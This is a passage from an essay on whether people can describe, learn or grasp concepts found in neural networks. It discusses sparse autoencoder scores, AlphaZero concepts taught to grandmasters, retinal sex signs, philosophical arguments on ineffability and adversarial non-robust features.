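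Scores for these features are often high. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.90 for autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. This score is not directly comparable with the 2023 result because it is based on classification, while the 2023 result measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A scorer can classify most texts correctly and still predict poorly how strongly each token activates the feature.

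The newer scores also miss some failures. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how often features activate on new texts generated to activate them. In one comparison, eight features had description scores above 0.9 but didn't activate on any of these texts. For three of them, the way the new texts began may be to blame. For the other five, the description may have captured what the known examples had in common but not what makes the feature activate. The paper also found features that activated on at least 80% of their new texts despite description scores of 0.6 or less, and these tended to look interpretable to a human reader.

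### What a high score proves

An untrained network has learned nothing, so it is a useful baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies whose parameters were replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and random models, then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions.

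The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the scorer was not accepting everything. That control removes any consistent link between a word and the activations it produces. A random network keeps that link, so it can have a feature that responds to one particular word even without training.

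Descriptions of such features may be accurate whether or not the network has learned anything. For example, "the word *go*" is a good description of a feature that responds only to "go". Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks were concentrated on fewer distinct tokens than those of the trained ones and didn't become more complex in later layers. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens from layer to layer. The description scores did not reflect this difference between the random and trained networks.

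Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only a little from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, though each figure comes from a single run, so the small difference may not mean much. The scores were also close on two other tests, at 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with individual features and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

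A high score can therefore be good evidence that a certain way of sorting texts has a description, provided that descriptions of other features score badly on the same texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends checking this, along with cases that fit the description but shouldn't activate the feature. A high score is much weaker evidence that the network learned this way of sorting or uses it for anything. It also doesn't establish that people could use the description, because the scorer is a language model and may rely on knowledge that most people lack.

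Autoencoders may also miss some features, which then never get described. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real networks are similar, good average scores leave out most of the rare concepts. People are also less likely to have words for things that rarely come up, so the missing concepts may be harder to describe than the ones in the sample.

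### What a low score might mean

The describing model may have missed a real pattern. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A model looking for a common topic would find nothing useful, although "misspelled words" is an adequate description. Their system uses three language models to describe each feature and three measures to score the descriptions, assuming that agreement makes a description more trustworthy. They acknowledge that the describing models may share biases. The scoring can also be wrong, which might explain the features that looked interpretable to people despite their low scores.

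Alternatively, the feature may not be a real unit of the model. An autoencoder can split one concept between two features, so that each responds to an arbitrary half of the terms from mathematics. "Mathematics" is then too broad for either feature, and a correct description would have to list the terms in its half. The counting argument does apply in this case because the division is arbitrary, but the description is long because of a fault in the autoencoder, not because the network has a difficult concept. Training another autoencoder on the same activations is a partial check. If its features still respond to mathematics but the division changes, the original division was probably an artefact.

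A third possibility is that the concept is real but takes more than 20 words to describe. Researchers could test this by allowing descriptions of 60 words and then 200, and measuring agreement at each length. They would have to use texts that the describer hadn't seen, since it could otherwise use the extra words to list its examples. A steady rise in agreement would show that the 20-word limit was too tight.

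If better describers, other autoencoders and longer descriptions all fail, words may not convey the concept. Such a concept would be easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues have an expert sort failures into categories, one of which, "noisy activation", is for features whose examples have no coherent pattern. An expert who sees no pattern can't tell from the examples alone whether none exists or whether people would need training to see it, as they do with the sex of day-old chicks. One way to find out would be to show people texts with the correct answers but no description, and see whether they get better at sorting new texts.

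## Concepts that people can learn only through training

Most people learn to recognise a close friend's handwriting by seeing her notes and cards, not by reading a description of how she forms her letters. To show that a machine has a teachable concept like this one, researchers need one experiment in which people learn the concept from examples and another in which good descriptions fail to teach it.

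### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, called such knowledge tacit and held that people know more than they can tell. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's complaint that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from putting it into words.

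Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. A laboratory's instructions might leave out that the flask has to be warm, because everyone there warms it without thinking. Newcomers might learn this by watching, but an observant visitor could write it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to work out how the body balances, but reading their equations would not teach a beginner to ride.

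Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's example is the rules for using a language. Nobody knows how to write out all these rules, and people learn them by living among others who follow them. Cycling also requires some collective tacit knowledge, since a rider has to fit in with the traffic.

The chick sexers' skill was at least partly relational, since Biederman and Shiffrar derived a usable rule from an interview and a set of pictures. Machine concepts can be more like balancing, because a person can't learn one by reading the numbers that specify its direction in a network's activations.

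### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (journal version 2025, preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

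AlphaZero consists of a network and a search. The network takes a chess position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these to explore possible continuations, and ends with a preferred line of moves and many lines that it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a preference for one line over another often reflects some concept, such as having more room for one's pieces, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

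Suppose the preferred line leads through positions with activations z₁⁺, z₂⁺ and so on up to z_T⁺, while an inferior line gives z₁⁻ to z_T⁻. The method looks for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T.

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the inferior one. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition as printed, so the actual computation presumably also required a minimum gap between the two lines.

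Many vectors fit a single pair of lines by chance, so Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that branch off at later moves. Each added line imposes further conditions on v.

They first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At the layer they relied on most, the conditions held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vectors for the strategic themes could also improve its play in puzzles on those themes, which suggests the vectors affect its choice of move.

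To find new concepts, the researchers used 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final program chose a different move from a weaker version saved earlier in its training. The final version had probably learned something late in training that mattered in these positions. It was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which is a large difference for programs this strong.

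### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the conditions for v. The student network was the latest version saved during AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

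Students that trained on the right prototypes improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and as many from AlphaZero's games. At one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from the human games 7,857, even though the human positions themselves were slightly more varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k basic directions taken from one set of games or the other:

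novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. That removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but avoid it in tournaments because one slip would lose the game, and the filter would still count that idea as new.

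### Four grandmasters

The puzzles were prototypes that had passed further checks. AlphaZero's estimate of the position had to match the results when it played the position out against itself, and its prediction of a win, loss or draw had to stay the same throughout the lines shown. The weaker version had to choose a different move. The researchers also removed endgames whose solutions were already known.

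The preprint thanks the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. It doesn't say who got which score. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage, and worked at home:

1. The player spent two hours choosing moves in the first set of puzzles and writing down the reasons.
2. The player spent one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles.
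3. The player spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed that the reasoning was wrong. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
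| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

These gains are calculated from the counts in the journal version. That version reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit the score of 7 out of 16 implied by the preprint. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

### Whether the players learned the concepts

All four players improved, but Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from two hours of practice on hard puzzles. An hour with AlphaZero's answers could also have taught the players that the right move was often quiet and odd-looking, regardless of the concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already look for non-obvious moves. That makes the effect less likely, but a player who went from none right to five may still have benefited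 from knowing what sort of answer to expect.

The experiment with networks included a comparison that the study of grandmasters lacked. Student networks that trained on random positions also improved, though less, which shows how much of a gain can be general rather than specific to the concept. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles.

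The study is also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But whole-number changes with that average and that split must have a standard error of about 0.32 or more, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement.

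Every puzzle was also an example of its concept, so the players never had to separate positions where the concept applied from similar ones where it didn't. Their scores therefore cover only half of the balanced agreement test. Someone who had learned to distrust the natural move would do well on these puzzles and badly on a set that included positions where the natural move was best.

Some wrong answers may not have been failures to learn. Players in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. In one puzzle, several moves led to a draw, and the player's choice didn't match AlphaZero's. In another, AlphaZero forced a draw at once. The grandmaster understood the move but rejected it, arguing that a person should keep playing because a human opponent might make a mistake.

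The first filter also means that the players' success rate can't be extended to AlphaZero's concepts in general. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network, an earlier version of the same program, could learn from examples. Some of the rejected candidates may have been too simple to be worth teaching, but others may have been too hard.

The players probably learned something from AlphaZero, since they had only an hour with its answers and all of them did better afterwards. It is much less clear whether they learned 13 separate concepts, a few of them, or a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays.

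### What the players could say

The players could explain individual moves very well. In one opening position, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and would then retreat to e3. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which several moves later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. After studying the lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why.

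Another puzzle for the same concept looked entirely different. AlphaZero made a modest queen move to prepare to advance a pawn that was sheltering its king. The grandmaster missed this too, and called the advance "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

What the two positions had in common was harder to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description would fit many good chess moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the common element isn't obvious and warn that their description may miss much of the concept.

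They also looked for links between the new concepts and ones that people had named. They found links from this concept to "space" and "recapture", which fits the examples. But the method drew 29% of all the possible links between concepts, so these two don't help much in identifying what sets this concept apart.

The study supports the claim that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, but it leaves open whether they need examples or could learn from a written description. The researchers used puzzles partly to avoid having to write descriptions, and they gave no player a description to learn from. A good chess writer with fifty of these positions might produce a page that worked as well as the hour spent on puzzles.

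### Signs of sex in the retina

In one case from medicine, researchers did find words for the concept. Neural networks can tell whether a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, comes from a man or a woman. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* notes that eye doctors can't do this better than chance. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to learn the difference from a network and teach it to doctors.

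Researchers trained a network on part of a collection of 4,746 retinal images and made pictures of what influenced its decisions. They treated these pictures as hints rather than explanations, and used them to come up with 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those held up again on another 400. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

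Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise then tried to tell people's sex from their retinas. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that both groups averaged 50% before training, the same as guessing, and improved afterwards. Delavari and colleagues give an effect size of 2.63 for the ophthalmologists, which means roughly that their average rose by more than two and a half times the typical spread between individual scores. Their paper describes the training session as brief.

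The test is stronger than the chess one in an important way, because participants had to sort cases of both kinds. Practice alone is also a less likely explanation, since looking at more retinas without being told the sex gives no clue about which are male.

It is less clear that this concept was teachable but not describable, since the five signs fit into two sentences. But a person who reads that male retinas are darker around the optic disc still has to learn how much darker, and "longer" vessels are longer than an average the reader has never seen. Some practice may be necessary even when the description is accurate. The session combined description with practice, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

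The signs may also cover only part of what networks detect. Yamashita and colleagues combined measurements of the retina and classified 77.9% of eyes correctly, which Delavari and colleagues consider far below the best networks. One network, trained on about 1.8 million images, scored 0.97, meaning it would rank a random pair of one male and one female eye correctly 97% of the time. The two figures aren't on the same scale, but they suggest that much of the difference between male and female eyes has yet to be described.

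### Go players after AlphaGo

The grandmasters had a few hours with AlphaZero, but professional Go players have had years with programs stronger than they are. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to estimate how good each decision was, which involved generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns.

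According to Scientific American, the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly steady for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. The improvement coincided with greater novelty, and Shin and colleagues say the programs "may have improved" human decisions.

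The timing strongly suggests that the programs contributed to the improvement. But a professional can play a better opening by memorising a program's moves, without learning any concept that would help in an unfamiliar position. Because another program measured the quality of play, copying a program's moves would also tend to raise a player's score. To find out whether players had learned something more general, researchers would need to look at how they play in positions unlike any they could have studied.

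### The zone of proximity

A beginner could spend the same hour with AlphaZero's lines and learn nothing from them. To see the point of the bishop move to g5, a player must already know why an advanced pawn can endanger a king and when giving up a queen makes sense. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a learner can do with help but not alone, an idea Hewitt and colleagues applied to new words. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because AlphaZero's concepts might fall within their zone.

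The same problem arose with networks. Chess was too complex for an untrained network to learn from the prototypes alone, so the student had to be a version of AlphaZero that could already play.

Expertise doesn't always help people learn these concepts. The ophthalmologists started at the same level as people with no medical training, and both groups learned. The retinal signs depend on comparing lengths and shades, which most people can do, whereas understanding AlphaZero's plans draws on years of chess experience.

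A learner's zone also changes as they learn. Someone who understands king safety can start to learn ideas that depend on it, so a concept that is too hard for a club player today may be learnable after several intermediate lessons. If someone fails to learn a concept in a fixed time, that is therefore only weak evidence that they couldn't learn it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn behind, but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept because that move seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn. Schut and colleagues thought the player hadn't learned the concept and might need more examples.

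Better help might also have worked. The players saw fixed lines, but they couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replied, as a pupil can with a coach. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction. They also point out that some of AlphaZero's moves are safe only because it can calculate so far ahead. A person may understand such a move once someone shows why it works and still be unable to find the next one at the board. In that case, the person can't calculate far enough ahead, and more examples of the concept won't fix that.

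### Evidence for a teachable concept

An experiment would need three groups of equally strong players to place one of AlphaZero's concepts at this grade. The first would study AlphaZero's answers to puzzles for the concept. The second would spend the same length of time reading the best available description, and the third would study answers to puzzles for other concepts. All three groups would then sort new positions by whether they fit the concept, including some that only appear to. The concept is teachable rather than describable if the first group alone reaches the required rate of agreement.

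The description has to be a serious attempt. People who have learned the concept should help write it, as the chick-sexing expert helped Biederman and Shiffrar, and the researchers should also try longer versions. The counting argument about description length can't settle whether a description could work, since AlphaZero's concepts aren't arbitrary sortings. Someone may find a sentence that works even after several failures, so placing a concept at this grade is always provisional in that respect.

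If players need only one or two examples, they probably had the concept already and lacked only a name for it. If even one person succeeds after training, that is enough to show that people can learthe concept, provided that a comparison group without the training fails.

Many concepts, possibly including the signs in the retina, will probably need both a description and practice. These count as teachable, because a description alone isn't enough to pass the test. The description can still make the training much shorter, and researchers could measure this effect by comparing how many examples learners need with and without it.

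## Concepts that may lie beyond human understanding

A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but it can't represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and no amount of teaching would change that. Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether there are facts that people are likewise unable to represent. Nobody could state an example, because stating it would show that people can represent it, but Hofweber points out that there can be general reasons to believe such facts exist.

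Philosophers developed most of the arguments for concepts beyond human understanding with gods, aliens and animals in mind, and not all of these arguments apply to neural networks.

### Senses, memory and concepts

People can't see ultraviolet light, but physicists detect it with instruments and understand it well. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a limit on what a creature can sense "perceptual closure". A creature may still be able to form a concept of something it can't sense, because people can form hypotheses about things they can't observe.

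A shortage of memory or time is a different obstacle. Hofweber imagines a list of the distances between every pair of grains of sand on earth. He puts the number of grains at about 10²⁴, which makes about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. A person could state any one of these distances but would die long before finishing the list. Hofweber calls the fact that the whole list would state "de facto ineffable", and he calls a fact "completely ineffable" if people couldn't think or say it even with unlimited time and memory.

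A concept is out of reach only if people lack the capacity to form it at all. Hofweber illustrates this with an imagined creature that grasps some truth and has also mastered our language. If it still couldn't convey that truth to us, no matter how hard it tried, the truth is beyond us in principle. Experiments with networks come nowhere near meeting this standard. AlphaZero, for example, had not mastered our language and couldn't answer the grandmasters' questions.

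People may also lack a concept or a theory only because it has never occurred to them. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) separates limits on a mind's stock of concepts from limits involving syntax, abduction (coming up with hypotheses) and the machinery that does the thinking. People could have every concept a hypothesis requires, fail to think of the hypothesis for centuries, and then understand it as soon as somebody suggested it.

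### The parity of 40 pixels

Suppose an image consists of 40 pixels, each black or white, and a network sorts such images by whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. Mathematicians call this property parity. If xᵢ is 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one, then

parity = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀) mod 2,

which is 1 when the number is odd and 0 when it is even. A child can understand this definition and apply it with a pencil in under a minute.

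Nobody sees at a glance whether a 40-pixel image has an even or odd number of black pixels, because the answer depends on every pixel. Someone who has looked at 39 of them knows nothing about the parity if the last is equally likely to be black or white. Estimating that about twenty pixels are black doesn't help, and neither does comparing the image with earlier examples, since changing any one pixel changes the parity. There are 2⁴⁰ possible images, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to memorise.

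Even small mistakes in reading the pixels matter. If a person misreads each pixel independently with probability e, the answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which happens with probability

½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)⁴⁰].

A person would be right only 72% of the time if they misread one pixel in a hundred, and 96% of the time if they misread one in a thousand.

The definitions of the first three grades include a time budget, but a claim that a concept belongs to the fourth has to hold for every budget. Suppose researchers trained people for a month on labelled images, showed them new ones for half a second each, and found a balanced agreement of 0.5. This result would show a limit on recognition, but it would not be evidence about understanding. The concept could be parity, which is describable for anyone who has a pencil and a minute.

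### Arguments that some concepts are closed to people

McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't let it grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and a person may be able to grasp properties that a monkey can't. McGinn suggests that people are cognitively closed to P, his name for whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

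McGinn assumes that P exists, because he thinks consciousness must have some natural explanation. He then argues that neither introspection nor the senses can reveal it. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and he thinks no spatial property could make its link to consciousness intelligible. People can also form concepts of things they don't observe, such as molecules, by imagining much smaller versions of familiar objects. But he holds that a concept introduced to explain physical observations will itself be physical, so people can't arrive at P this way.

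His critics dispute the link between how people form concepts now and what they could ever grasp. In *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, Arias Domínguez (2019) argues that the thesis rests on naive empiricism and fits badly with intellectual history. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) makes the objection stated in its title. People might be able to write down, test and use a theory that never feels satisfying to a human mind, as may already be the case with quantum mechanics.

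McGinn's standard is also harder to meet than the agreement test, which measures only recognition. If P is present exactly when a creature is conscious, someone who could always tell conscious creatures from unconscious ones would pass the test for P even with no idea what P is. A concept could therefore be closed in McGinn's sense without being out of reach as the fourth grade defines it.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argues more generally that the mind's inborn make-up constrains which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. He calls this thesis epistemic boundedness. He reasons that people can entertain a hypothesis only if they can express it in the concepts available to them, and that the mind's make-up limits which concepts those are. There may therefore be true hypotheses that no human can consider.

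One objection to Fodor is that people can acquire concepts by deferring to experts and instruments, as the car owner does with the differential, so the available concepts aren't fixed from within. This objection is weaker for machine concepts, because deference needs an expert who has the concept, and the only expert might be the network. Another objection is that a constraint need not exclude anything. All English texts use the same 26 letters, and this doesn't prevent anyone from writing about a new subject. Fodor's argument works only if the constraints on human concepts do rule some concepts out.

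In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues by analogy that there could be things humans can't conceive of. Some people never develop beyond the mental level of a nine-year-old, and they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like this, the theorem would still be true, but no human could conceive of it. Nagel thinks other beings could understand things that we can't, just as we understand things that these people can't. Hofweber makes the same argument using a honeybee, and adds that the superior beings don't have to exist, since the facts they would grasp exist either way.

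The assumption that the scale continues upwards is open to doubt. The difference between a bee and a person is evidence that minds can be more limited than ours, but not that ours are limited in the same way. Hofweber answers that if people could represent every fact, two very different things, the facts and our capacity to represent them, would coincide exactly, and that would need an explanation. Human minds evolved to deal with things like food and predators, so there is no obvious reason why they should be able to represent everything else.

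Hofweber nevertheless thinks there is good but not conclusive reason to reject an assumption behind all these arguments, that talk about facts refers to things that exist independently of our language. *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* (Hofweber, 2005) explored the alternative for properties. On that view, "There is a property that Clinton and Reagan share" is a way of saying that both are tall, or both are slim, or both like sushi, and so on through every predicate in the speaker's language. If talk about facts works the same way, "every fact" covers only what people can in principle state, and no fact is ineffable.

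That conclusion would be little help to someone studying a network. The network sorts images into two groups, and the meaning of the word "fact" doesn't affect how it does so or whether people can learn to do the same.

### Untranslatable schemes and universal explainers

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) questions whether the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes sense. He treats two languages as sharing a conceptual scheme if speakers can translate one into the other, so a different scheme would have to belong to a language we couldn't translate. He doubts that anything could convince us that an activity was a language if we couldn't translate any of it.

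One suggestion is that the sentences of an untranslatable language would be largely true. Davidson answers that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language such as German to imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The words "snow is white" translate the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

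Someone might try to show by stages that a language could be untranslatable into English. In this scenario, English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no English speaker can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated their words correctly.

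Nagel rejects the step in Davidson's argument that ties truth to what we can translate. A philosopher in a world of permanent nine-year-olds could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that nothing lay beyond nine-year-olds' understanding. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) instead argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the absence of untranslatable languages to the absence of alternative conceptual schemes.

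Even if Davidson is right, individual concepts may still be out of reach. He accepts that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, as long as the two languages have enough in common for us to identify the gap. A network that sorts most photographs as people do, but has one feature that nobody can interpret, would fit that description.

Davidson's discussion of partial failures of translation is more useful for interpreting networks. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use "yawl" for both. Davidson thinks no general principle can force us to decide whether someone who thinks differently from us has different beliefs or different concepts. When a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", we can likewise say either that it has made a mistake about cats or that its category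 isn't *cat*.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and he thinks that human brains are universal in this sense too. People can make up for their limited speed and memory with notebooks and machines. Deutsch says that if some other being could understand things that we couldn't, even with this help, the world would not be explicable, and that believing in such things would be like believing in the supernatural.

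Critics can accept all of Deutsch's claims about computers and still deny that running a program amounts to understanding. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a network that classifies images. If the network needed a billion multiplications per image and each took ten seconds, one image would take more than 300 years. The clerk would get the right answer without knowing what the images in a group had in common. Deutsch could reply that the clerk has followed the network's program, whereas understanding requires a different program that explains the first one. That may be true, but universality doesn't guarantee that people can find such an explanation, or that a short one exists.

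Deutsch does have a good answer to one of McGinn's comparisons. McGinn suggests that it would be dogmatic to claim that humans can know everything, and asks us to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnons. But Cro-Magnons were biologically modern humans, and a Cro-Magnon child who went to school today could presumably learn physics. They lacked teachers and several thousand years of earlier discoveries.

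### Naming what one cannot grasp

Some concepts seem out of reach only because a language lacks words for them. Hofweber observes that Ancient Greek had no expression for the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. English presumably lacks expressions that future languages will have. But an Ancient Greek with a can of Diet Pepsi in front of him could have said "tasting better than this", so he could understand the concept. The comparison gives us reason to expect new words in English, but not concepts that people can't learn.

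In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (Eklund, 2024), Matti Eklund calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression or ways of combining them. Lacking nouns doesn't make a language alien in this sense. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, people say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" for "the moon rose above the river". IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, in which Eklund presents his view to a general audience, notes that this language still uses verbs. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Alien Structure*, a review of his book, reports his main argument that it would be a miracle if the languages familiar to us included every possible kind.

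An obvious way to express alien concepts is to borrow the alien words. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) imagines an angel using the word "flurg" and us stipulating that F refers to whatever angels mean by it. Eklund replies that we could then refer to the thing but wouldn't represent it as angels do. In his terms, our language would describe it without *presenting* it.

Richardson rejects this distinction as a claim about language. Even the letter "A" could present the fact that Socrates is wise, if the crossbar stood for Socrates, the two slanting strokes stood for wisdom, and the join between them stood for his having it. In principle, people could design symbols that matched the structure of any alien expression. But they might lack direct understanding, in which a hearer takes in the content of a sentence simply by hearing it. Richardson therefore calls a language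 alien if understanding all of it directly takes cognitive resources that human languages don't require.

Hofweber allows that borrowing an alien predicate might be enough to represent a property without being enough to understand it. A researcher who can refer to an uninterpreted feature only by its number is in a similar position. Being able to name a concept is therefore no evidence that humans can understand it.

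### Image patterns that people do not notice

The best candidates for machine concepts beyond human understanding come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. An altered photograph of a dog can look unchanged to a person while the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often contain patterns that help predict what is in a photograph, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as a malfunction.

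They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. For a choice between two classes, let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if

𝔼[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that on average it points towards the right class. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

𝔼[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

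A useful but non-robust feature satisfies only the first condition. To find out whether networks learn features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs.
2. They picked a new class for each photograph, such as "cat" for a dog, and altered the pixels slightly so that the network would give that answer.
3. They labelled the altered dog "cat", which looks like a mistake to a person.
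4. They trained a second network from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they picked the new class at random. In another they always moved each class to the next one on the list.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
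| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% or 11%. The last row has the lowest scores but is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labeled as the next class, a network that relied on what people see would give real dogs that label too, and would score close to zero. The second network must have learned from something in the small alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

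Other researchers qualified this conclusion. In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that some robust information had leaked into the version with random classes, but he found none in the other version. In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a second network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are mere faults. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the non-robust features were far less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. The patterns may therefore depend on how a network learned as well as on what cats look like.

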